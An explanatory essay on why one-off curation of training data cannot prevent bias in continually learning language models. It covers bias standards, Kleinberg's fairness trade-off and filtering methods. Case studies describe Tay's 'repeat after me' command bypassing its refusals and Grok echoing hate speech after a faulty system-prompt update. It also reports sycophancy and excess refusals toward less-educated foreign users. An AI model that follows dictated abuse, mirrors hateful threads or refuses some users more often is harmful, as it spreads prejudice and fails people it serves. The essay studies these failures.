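# Limits of pre-training data curation for preventing bias in continually learning systems

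## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Developers filter and clean this text first, partly to keep its writers' prejudices out of the finished system. Many of these systems keep changing after release because they learn from their users, new web pages or text they produced themselves.

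Suppose a company builds an assistant by removing abusive pages from its training text and balancing the sources that remain, then tests the assistant for bias and is satisfied with the results. Over the next year the assistant holds a million conversations, and the company uses them to improve it. The company didn't clean those conversations as carefully as the original text, and the people in them are not a representative sample of the population. Can the initial cleaning keep the assistant free of bias at the end of that year?

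### Training and curation

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the correct word slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, including manners its developers did not want it to learn.

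Later training narrows the range of outputs the model is likely to produce. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, such as examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, and the scores often come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one.

Curation means choosing, filtering, reweighting or rewriting training data. In one-off curation, a developer does this once, before deployment. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, sort the faults that curation has to deal with into low quality (duplicated or corrupted text), skewed distribution (some subjects crowd out others) and unethical content. A filter for abusive pages addresses only part of the last group, so the filtered data can still underrepresent much of the world.

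### Bias needs a standard

Danks and London (2017) write in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard". The same output can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers. If an assistant writes a hundred stories, each about an aerospace engineer, and makes eight of the engineers women, it matches the labour statistics but departs from equal representation. If it makes fifty of them women, it does the reverse. Danks and London also point out that a developer may want training data that misdescribes the present, so that the system meets a moral standard that current conditions do not.

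Whether a system is biased also depends on where it is used. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) write in *Algorithmic bias* that the same program for deciding which students need support could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. So a system's bias can change when different people start using it, even if the system itself stays the same.

Bias here means that a system's outputs systematically depart from a stated standard in a way that disadvantages a group or a view, or distorts the truth. Isolated mistakes do not count. Researchers tend not to state the standard they are using. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, repeats a complaint from earlier surveys that many studies never connect their work to an established definition of bias.

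Four kinds of bias come up repeatedly in the research, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

*Stereotyped associations*, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman or a criminal is a foreigner, are the most familiar form of bias. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a widely used survey, counts them among representational harms, which it separates from allocational harms, in which a group loses out on resources or opportunities. Representational harms can lead to allocational ones, for instance when an employer uses a model with such associations to sort job applications.

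*Unequal accuracy* means that a system serves some people worse than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3, all leading models at the time, multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On a thousand science questions, GPT-4's drop was too small to be statistically significant. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and as the researchers admit, such sketches tend toward caricature, which may exaggerate the effect.

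*Political or commercial slant* means favouring a party, cause or product more than the stated standard justifies. An assistant has a commercial slant if it recommends one firm's vacuum cleaners more often than independent tests justify.

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic system repeats the user's mistake, echoes the user's politics, or withdraws a correct answer when the user objects. Sycophancy is judged against the truth, and it need not harm any particular group. Poole-Dayan and her colleagues suspect that later training is partly responsible, since people who rate answers on subjects they know little about probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. If that is right, cleaning the pre-training text will do little to reduce sycophancy.

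### Toxicity is something else

Many studies of curation measure toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful wording, which is easier to measure than bias. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) treats toxicity as a property of a single text and bias as a difference between two distributions of texts. A classifier can therefore score the toxicity of one sentence, but measuring bias requires comparing two distributions. If *p*(*x* | *a*) is the probability that a model produces text *x* when group *a* is the subject, the paper's measure of bias is the total variation distance between *p*(*x* | *a* = 0) and *p*(*x* | *a* = 1). This is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is zero when the model writes the same things equally often about both groups.

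A chatbot that insulted everyone in the same words and at the same rate would therefore be toxic but, by this measure, unbiased.

Text can also be biased without being toxic. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took care records of 617 older people in London, made a gender-swapped copy of each, and had several language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma often played down the women's needs. In one pair, its summary listed the man's treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but described the woman, whose record was otherwise identical, as having "subsequent health complications". Every sentence is polite and would pass a toxicity filter, but care managers use such notes to decide who gets help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on the same records.

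Reducing toxicity can make social bias worse. When Yang and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2, an early language model, the one that reduced toxicity most also increased social bias. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces a related effect to the datasets that teach a program to recognise toxicity, in which the label "toxic" appears too often with African American English and with mentions of minorities. As a result, models steered away from toxicity got worse at handling both.

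### Four routes for new data

A continually learning system is a deployed system whose behaviour depends on data it receives after release. New data can affect this behaviour in four ways.

The most direct form of continual learning is an *update to the weights*, in which the developer trains the model further on new data and each update builds on the last. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a small version in which researchers wrote twenty facts, one after another, into the open Qwen3 models and checked after later updates whether the earlier facts were still usable. Commercial versions also exist. The coding tool Cursor, for example, frequently updates its models using its users' reactions.

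With *periodic retraining*, the developer collects new data for months, trains a new version and replaces the old one. The developer can curate the new data before each retraining, and one who always does so no longer relies on one-off curation.

A system with *memory* keeps its weights fixed but stores notes from past interactions and reads them later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave unchanging models a store of short rules drawn from earlier successes, failures and corrections. All three work for a company called The Memory Company. The models completed more tasks as the store filled, while the same models without it did not improve. Each of two models also did better when it read the store the other had built. The experiment measured task success, not bias, but a skewed rule could presumably pass from one model to another in the same way.

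*Retrieval* fetches outside text, such as web pages or posts, for the model to read while it answers. Even if the system keeps nothing, its answers change as the web changes.

On a strict definition, only the first two routes are learning. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, count a system as learning only if experience durably changes the state that processes future inputs. A system that only takes notes has the same weights after any number of sessions as it had at the start (θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> in their notation), so without its notes it is only as competent as it was on its first day. By contrast, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging memory by whether it improves later actions, and holds that continual learning does not strictly require changing the weights.

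This dispute matters for a theory of expertise but much less for bias, because the person who receives an output has no interest in where its cause lies. In the Poole-Dayan experiment, biographies of a few sentences in the input lowered accuracy without changing any weights. The researchers therefore warned that ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps such details about users between conversations, could make unequal treatment worse. Xu and colleagues, although strict about the word "learning", describe how a system that saves notes automatically can carry a planted instruction from one session into later ones. So the question about curation arises for all four routes.

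The routes differ in how easily a developer can undo the damage. An operator can usually find a stored note and delete it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* observes that an experience is far harder to trace or delete once training has spread it across the weights, and that repeated updates can turn passing feedback into lasting behaviour. Updates also make safety documents out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that every safety review and test report from before release applies to one specific set of weights, so after an update the operator's documents describe a model no longer in service. Storing experience in memory leaves the tested weights unchanged, but a similar problem remains because those weights were tested with different notes, or none.

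### The argument against relying on curation

The case that one-off curation cannot do the job has four premises.

1. Curation does not yield an unbiased start.
2. Later learning can change what curation settled.
3. Data that arrives after release is not held to the curated standard, because some of it is hostile and some is sincere but skewed.
4. The system influences its own later data, so a small skew can grow.

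Therefore one-off curation is not sufficient to keep a continually learning system free of bias.

Each premise has some initial support. On the first, Chen and colleagues think it technically impossible to find and remove every biased sample from collections of this size. Removing the obvious markers of a group does not help much either, because other details convey the same information. Fazelpour and Danks note that in the United States, a postal code is a fair guide to race. In ordinary prose, the markers can hardly be removed at all. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who had an easy time on her trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. The sentence would not make sense without "Portugal".

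On the second premise, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples, and the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from it rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. This result concerns refusals, which the model learned after pre-training, and not social bias or anything that curation of pre-training data had settled, so premise 2 needs separate evidence. The result may even favour curation. Bach and colleagues link the loss of refusals to a tendency of models to revert towards their pre-trained state, and if that tendency is general, well-curated pre-training would give them a better state to revert to.

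A famous example of the hostile half of premise 3 is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting abuse in 2016. In the sincere half, customers who like to hear that they are right will reward an assistant for telling them so. Fazelpour and Danks illustrate the loop in premise 4 with their university example, where this year's decisions about student support affect who succeeds, and therefore the records used to make next year's predictions.

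The conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3, but not on premise 1. Even if curation gives the assistant a perfect start, so that premise 1 is false, the assistant can still end its year biased if later learning can shift what curation settled and data that would shift it arrives. Both conditions are necessary, because bad data cannot bias a model that later learning cannot change, and a model that can change stays unbiased as long as its data is good. Whether any dataset is ever truly clean is therefore irrelevant for this purpose. Premise 4 affects how severe the bias becomes, since a skew that might otherwise stay small or fade as other data arrives may instead reinforce itself.

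The conclusion that one-off curation is "not sufficient" means only that it cannot guarantee to prevent bias. Curation could still help by leaving less bias to spread or by making a model slower to pick up more.

### Free of bias, or within a limit

Reasonable standards of fairness can contradict each other, so perhaps no method can make a system free of bias. If so, it would be unfair to fault curation for not achieving this.

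The best-known proof concerns risk scores, such as the estimates some American courts use of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three requirements. The first is that scores be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are arrested again. The second is that people who are arrested again have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not arrested again do too.

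Let *p* be the share of a group that is arrested again, *x* the average score of those people and *y* the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *p*, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and hence *y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

The other two demands require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups, so the left-hand side is the same for both. If the groups differ in *p*, the right-hand sides differ and the equation cannot hold for both. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues show that approximate versions of the three demands conflict in the same way, whether a person or an algorithm assigns the scores.

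Some critics think the conflict is overstated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that a calibrated score can distinguish high-risk from low-risk people equally well in each group, and that the standard that conflicts with calibration is a poor one for risk scores. That may be right, but it resolves the conflict by choosing one standard over another, and someone has to make that choice. The choice is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because it writes stories, sorts applications and summarises care records for very different populations. Anthis and colleagues conclude that no such model can be fair across all these contexts, but they still think it is worth testing for fairness in particular ones.

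A weaker aim remains possible, which is to choose a standard, a measure, the people and the use in question, and keep the measured bias within a stated limit. Bach and colleagues frame their own problem this way, requiring the loss of safety since the start to stay below a tolerance δ after every update. A limit on bias must also include the bias present at release. If *b*<sub>0</sub> is the bias at release on some fixed test and *d*<sub>t</sub> is the change by update *t*, the requirement is *b*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>t</sub> ≤ *L* for every *t*. Suppose the standard is equal accuracy for native and non-native speakers, and the developer will tolerate a gap of three percentage points. Good curation might bring the gap at release down to one point. The gap could then grow by at most two points as the assistant learns from its million conversations.

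## What users' posts did to two chatbots: Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025

Microsoft filtered Tay's data, tested the chatbot and released it, and within a day it was posting abuse that users had encouraged. The case appears to support premises 2 and 3, but it supports premise 2 only if Tay learned the abuse from those users. The abuse could have got into its tweets in at least two other ways, and Microsoft has never published the mechanism.

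### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated how Americans aged 18 to 24 talk online. Vanian (2016) reported on launch day, in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, that the company had built it from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

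Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. They baited the bot more or less at random for almost six hours but, in Thomas's judgement, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. That day Tay praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted the game designer Zoe Quinn. It signed off just past midnight, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2016), a public collection of reports on AI failures. This was about 16 hours after its first message, and Microsoft then kept it offline.

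By then Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's 2019 review of the case, *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. That is about a hundred a minute, far too many for staff to read. One offensive reply in every thousand would have produced nearly a hundred offensive tweets, enough for a day of headlines. The people who analysed Tay quoted its most striking tweets but did not work out what share of the total was offensive. The case therefore shows toxicity, and some plainly false and antisemitic statements, but not how systematic any bias was.

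Tay came back online on 30 March, which Microsoft said was an accident. According to Know Your Meme, it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before the company took it down again.

### What Microsoft had done beforehand

Microsoft claimed to have curated Tay's data. According to Hobson, who wrote about the affair that month, the company said Tay's main source was public data that the team had anonymised, modelled, cleaned and filtered. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote in its later apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that Microsoft had also "implemented a lot of filtering", studied how diverse groups of users interacted with the bot, and stress-tested it. Tay gave prepared answers on some subjects. New America mentions one on Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold, and Thomas found another on Gamergate, an online harassment campaign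 that had targeted Quinn.

Of Microsoft's safeguards for Tay, only the cleaning of the public training data counts as curation. The prepared answers and the vulgarity filters that Microsoft employees described to BuzzFeed News controlled what the finished bot posted. No one outside the company can judge how well the data was cleaned. New America complains that Microsoft identified it only as "public data" and did not release it for inspection.

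### Did Tay learn from its users?

Most people who remember Tay remember it as a chatbot that learned hate speech from internet users. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gave this account at the time, describing Tay as absorbing users' hate speech until it produced such language unprompted. Microsoft encouraged this reading in its first statement, which said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made a scheduling assistant, inferred from Microsoft's earlier work that Tay probably drew on a "living corpus" to which it kept adding its own conversations. The AI Incident Database has preserved his analysis.

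If this explanation is right, hostile data from users took only hours to override the filtered data the company started with. That would make Tay about as direct as evidence from a single incident can be against relying on curation.

But "learns" can mean several things. One of Tay's developers, quoted in Walker (2016), had said that Tay gets smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". Vanian also reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. This kind of learning is a memory about one user, so a troll could use it to spoil Tay's replies to himself but not its replies to anyone else.

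Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, write that Tay could store and search past conversations and use them to rank possible replies. If such a store takes in new conversations immediately, abuse can spread further, because one user's line can reappear in a reply to another. Neff and Nagy write that Tay learned from its users, but they do not show that the store worked this way, and they say that explaining Tay's inner workings is not their goal. They studied a thousand tweets to see how people talked about the bot.

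Later writers have been less careful. In *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) state as fact that Tay added every conversation to a database and trained itself on each one, citing Neff and Nagy. To illustrate this, they print four tweets, beginning with one that calls humans "super cool" and ending with one that praises Hitler. Four tweets chosen from 96,000 cannot show a trend, and Hobson uses the wording of the last one as his example of what people could make Tay post by dictating it.

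Good evidence that Tay learned from users would be an offensive reply to a neutral question, composed of words that other users had sent it that day and that were not in its older data. Thomas looked for something close to this.

### The echo command

Thomas at first believed that dictated text had entered Tay's language system, where it became "reusable and remixable" in later conversations. He withdrew the claim the same day, after searching and finding no evidence that Tay ever reused dictated text. Tay seemed to repeat the text once, and the trolls then shared screenshots, which could easily leave out the command.

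Davi Ottenheimer, the blogger who had first spotted the trick, wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he had looked at tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that dictation had almost always caused the objectionable ones. However, he published only a small, non-random sample. The Verge, a technology news site, also searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written but that some of the weirder ones were unprompted.

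In an exchange quoted in the BuzzFeed News article, the "repeat after me" command bypassed Tay's other defences. A user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The same user then used the command, and Tay repeated the remark. Tay's feature for circling a face in a photograph and writing a message over it had a similar weakness, and users sent it pictures of Hitler.

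In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced the command to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot built from hand-written rules. One rule makes the program return whatever text follows "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used ALICE's rules or something similar, and that poor testing had left this rule in. The match is suggestive but inexact, since a live version of ALICE answered with three dots when Thomas typed "repeat after me". He acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code.

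If the echo command explains the abuse, Tay has almost no bearing on curation, because a bot would repeat dictated abuse even if it had been trained on clean text or could not learn at all. Microsoft would have released a bot with a fault that better testing could have caught. The abuse would not count as poisoning, since the planted text would not have changed the system.

Dictation does not explain all of Tay's offensive replies. In Google's stored copy of one Twitter thread, Thomas found one with no command before it. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas took this for the typical output of a program that builds sentences from associations in a large body of text and gets the associations wrong. New America cites another reply, in which Tay said the Holocaust was made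 up after being asked whether it had happened. Replies like these must have come from text that Tay had taken in, but that text could have been either that day's posts from users or the data Microsoft started with.

### Data that was dirty from the start

In *TayAndYou*, the machine learning writer Smerity blamed Tay's starting data, arguing that the bot "was toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". By this account, many of Tay's most noticed replies, both clever and offensive, were near copies of old tweets, and Tay may not have learned anything after release. The post provides limited evidence for this. It doesn't count the duplicates, and the only one it describes in detail, a copy of a month-old tweet, is witty rather than abusive. Still, a bot that reproduces month-old tweets is getting them from its original data, not from that day's users.

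If this explanation is right, the curation itself failed, which supports premise 1. It also makes curation look more useful, since stricter cleaning would have prevented some of the damage. Smerity suggested at least filtering out training text that discussed Hitler, which might have prevented the Gervais reply but not the replies that users dictated.

All three explanations could be true of different tweets. Lee's apology best fits the echo command, because he blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "vulnerability" the company was working to fix, but he never said what the vulnerability was. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, insisted that it was only a search engine. That would fit Smerity's account, since a search engine returns existing text, but Thomas had no way to check the commenter's claim.

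### What Tay can and cannot support

Tay was based on the technology behind XiaoIce, a similar chatbot Microsoft already had in China. Lee wrote that some 40 million people used XiaoIce, and nothing like Tay's collapse had happened there. According to Neff and Nagy, the head of XiaoIce's development team claimed that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". If so, learning from users does not by itself make a chatbot abusive, and a lot depends on who the users are and where they use it. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, and New America adds that speech in China is more restricted.

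This fits premise 3, which concerns the quality of the data that arrives after release. But the comparison is a poor experiment because the two bots differed in language, training data, platform and moderation. It is also not clear that XiaoIce would repeat text on command. If it would not, Tay's echo command could explain the whole difference in outcome.

Thomas also quotes a programmer whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after it went live. Using the bot's logs, the programmer traced the change to one vitriolic user. The programmer left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and some months later it made racist remarks much less often but had not stopped. This is only an anecdote from an online forum about a hobbyist's bot, but it is better evidence of learning than anything outsiders have produced about Tay, because the programmer could see what the bot had taken in.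 It also suggests that later conversations can reduce a bias without removing it.

Tay is good evidence that hostile users can find a public chatbot within hours, and that a large company's filters and stress tests can miss an obvious vulnerability. Developers of later chatbots had reason to make them ignore trolls. But Tay is weak evidence for premise 2. Nobody outside Microsoft has shown that Tay's abuse of one user changed how it answered another, or that anything its curators had removed came back through learning. Only an experiment that compares the same model before and after it learns from known data can establish either claim.

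### Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users on X (formerly Twitter) call it into a conversation by writing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. This time the company published an explanation of how it happened.

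According to xAI (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to those that govern Grok's replies. The company switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. Its engineers removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered and found three lines responsible. The lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces, told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

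With these instructions in place, Grok prioritized matching the earlier posts in a thread and reinforced any hate speech in them. The company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using its models was affected. It deleted the instructions, then re-ran simulated versions of the threads that had triggered this behavior.

On this account, Grok copied the attitude of a thread, a subtler form of what Tay did when it repeated users' words on the command "repeat after me". Both companies had tested their chatbots beforehand. xAI said it evaluates each model alone, then connects it to X and tests the combination, including its instructions, against the range of people who use the site. The update changed those instructions after the tests, so the results no longer applied to the running system.

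This explanation may be incomplete, since an accident in the code is less embarrassing for xAI than a fault in its model, and Musk himself blamed the model. In a post quoted by News From The States, he wrote that his team had spent hours on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He had already raised the problem weeks before the incident, when Axios reported his plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result, which would be curation on an enormous scale.

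The timing is also uncertain. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported that, on the day itself, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had already used one of its stock phrases hundreds of times. If many of those uses date from before 7 July, a 16-hour fault cannot explain them. xAI had also been deliberately changing Grok's instructions. Fortune (2025) reported a new line telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and quoted the programmer Lucas Hansen, who noted that changing the system prompt can alter behaviour quickly without fully updating the model.

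Better curation might have made Grok less able to imitate extremists, or more inclined to refuse, but outsiders cannot determine whether it would have. xAI publishes its system prompts, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the company discloses little about its training data. The ablations varied the instructions and kept the model fixed, so they can show that those three lines made this model misbehave, but not whether a model trained on different text would have behaved as badly with the same lines.

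### Whether reading posts counts as learning

If xAI's account is correct, Grok's weights did not change during or after the incident, and deleting a few lines of instructions was enough to restore its earlier behaviour. In that case, Grok learned nothing from the posts it read, by the strict definition that Xu and colleagues use.

Grok's replies nevertheless depended on uncurated text that arrived after release, so on the broader definition it was a continually learning system, and users' posts reached it by the retrieval route. The posts bypassed what curation had built into the weights without changing it, so Grok supports premise 2 only for systems that take in new text through retrieval. For those systems the danger is clear, because cleaning the training text does not clean the thread that the model is about to answer.

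Posts on X may also affect Grok's weights, though more slowly. In a statement posted through Grok's account on 8 July and quoted by Axios, xAI said X's millions of users help it "update the model where training could be improved". It did not explain what the updates involve.

A week after the incident, as Willison recorded, xAI admitted that its new model, Grok 4, gave a bad answer when users asked for its surname. It has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the "MechaHitler" posts. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it also looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. In one test described by The Decoder (2025), a question about Israel and the Palestinians led it to search X for Musk's posts. In this case, the model picked up a political slant by retrieving sincere statements rather than trolling.

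xAI dealt with both faults by changing the instructions again. It told Grok to reach its own view on contested questions and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The company had been able to delete the three lines that set off the original posts, but the meme was on other people's websites, and all xAI could do was tell the model not to look for it.

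## What filtering before training removes and what it leaves

Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered the public data behind Tay, but never explained how. Other developers have published enough about their methods to test premise 1, that curation does not yield an unbiased start.

### From a web crawl to a training set

Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of the web. Most of a snapshot is unusable. C4, an English training set that many developers have used, comes from the April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and that C4's makers kept 156 billion of them.

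A developer first chooses sources. Google trained its early model BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books without filtering either. OpenWebText consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as long as the link had at least three upvotes. Other developers take a whole web crawl and remove sites that appear on a blocklist. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one such list, which schools normally use to control internet access and which has about 3.7 million entries for adult content.

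The next step is often a word blocklist. C4 excludes every page that contained any entry on a list of "bad words", which was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes "sex", so the filter can remove medical advice along with pornography. It doesn't remove a page that expresses contempt for immigrants in polite language.

A trained classifier takes more of the text into account. Its developers collect examples that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and train a small model to give any new page a score between 0 and 1. They then choose a cut-off and discard every page that scores above it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered C4 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. A cut-off of 0.95 removed 2% of the data, and one of 0.3 removed 39%. The tool's documentation recommends anything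 from 0.3 to 0.9, so two developers can follow it and end up with very different training sets.

Developers also use classifiers to judge quality, usually by how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or published books. These filters remove little toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that books scored among the highest of their sources for quality and also contained the most profanity and sexual content. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested a quality filter built from Wikipedia on samples of Common Crawl. The filter removed 15% of all sentences but less than a tenth of those that toxicity filters had flagged, which is fewer than deleting 15% of sentences at random would have removed.

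Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, mainly to avoid wasting training on repeated text. It can also affect bias by accident. If a thousand sites have reprinted the same prejudiced article, deduplication leaves one copy.

Finally, a developer can reweight the sources so that training draws on some more often than others, or leave some out entirely. Longpre and colleagues left out one group of sources at a time from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. Removing books, which made up 7% of the data, reduced the model's toxic output by about 6% but also made the model worse at answering questions. Removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, increased toxic output by about 4%.

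### What developers disclose

It is hard to know how many of these steps a given company takes. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for dealing with harmful text into eight strategies. Most are versions of the steps above. The others are involving people directly and applying an in-house safety policy. For example, the makers of the open model BLOOM asked research communities to pick websites. Google disclosed roughly nothing about Gemini beyond its use of an in-house policy.

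For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, the survey found no mention of any such strategy. Their developers may still have filtered the data, since Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. But outsiders cannot check undisclosed filters, and Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have become less open since the first wave of interest in the subject. They also found few attempts to keep filters from reducing the amount of text about disadvantaged groups. One exception is Dolma, an open training set whose makers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

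### How harmless sentences add up to a bias

Blocklists and classifiers filter one page or sentence at a time. Yang and colleagues define bias as a difference between distributions, so a corpus can be biased even if no single sentence in it is.

Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, such as "The nurse checked the chart before she went home". The pronoun is "she" in 900,000 of them and "he" in the other 100,000. None of the sentences is abusive, so a toxicity classifier scores each one close to zero, and a filter with any sensible cut-off keeps them all.

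Now a model learns to predict the pronoun. Let *q* be the probability it gives to "she". Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, so its average penalty is

−0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*).

This loss is lowest where 0.9/*q* = 0.1/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.9. A model that does its training task well therefore learns the association exactly as strongly as the corpus contains it.

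As with the aerospace engineers, whether 90% counts as bias depends on the standard. But many systems pick the most probable word or strongly favour it. A system that always picks it will write "she" for every nurse, which matches neither the labour statistics nor equal representation.

A stricter toxicity filter does little to correct a skewed association. Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences about nurses, 90% using "she" and the rest "he". If 2,000 of the "she" sentences also say that nursing is women's work, and a filter removes them all, the share of "she" falls to 89.98%. To reach 50% by deletion, the developer would also have to remove about 800,000 harmless sentences. The developer could instead count each "he" sentence nine times, or rewrite about 400,000 of the "she" sentences with "he". But all of these repairs require the developer to have thought of nurses and gender.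 The same million sentences also associate nurses with ages, nationalities, accents and rates of pay, and correcting one proportion can disturb another.

Dodge and colleagues gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model trained on C4, 294,000 questions about pairs of people from 15 ethnic groups. In a typical question, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman were taking a class together, and the model had to choose which was a bad driver, though nothing in the question indicated the answer. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for the flattering questions and "Arab" for the unflattering ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

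That gap remained after all of C4's filters had been applied. It was 4.5 percentage points in articles from the *New York Times* and zero in those from Al Jazeera, so a developer could shrink it by reweighting sources, although Dodge and colleagues doubt that choosing sources could control many biases at once. They did not show that the word counts caused the model's answers. UnifiedQA was also fine-tuned after pre-training on C4, which could account for part of the bias. Testing whether the gap caused the bias would require retraining the model on a version of C4 without it.

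### Text that goes out with the abuse

Filters can also create bias by removing some people's writing more often than others'. The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study of C4's blocklist by Dodge and colleagues. Using a program that estimates a text's dialect, they calculated that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in English typical of Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% in English typical of white Americans. Groups of largely sexual pages made up 31% of what the list removed, and the rest included pages on medicine, science and law. Of the sampled pages it removed that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian".

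Few developers would rely on such a crude list today, but later filters have a similar tendency. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) compared how 16 automated filters scored web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. The researchers also examined 12 open training sets and estimated that as few as 0.007% of the documents in one set contained African American Language.

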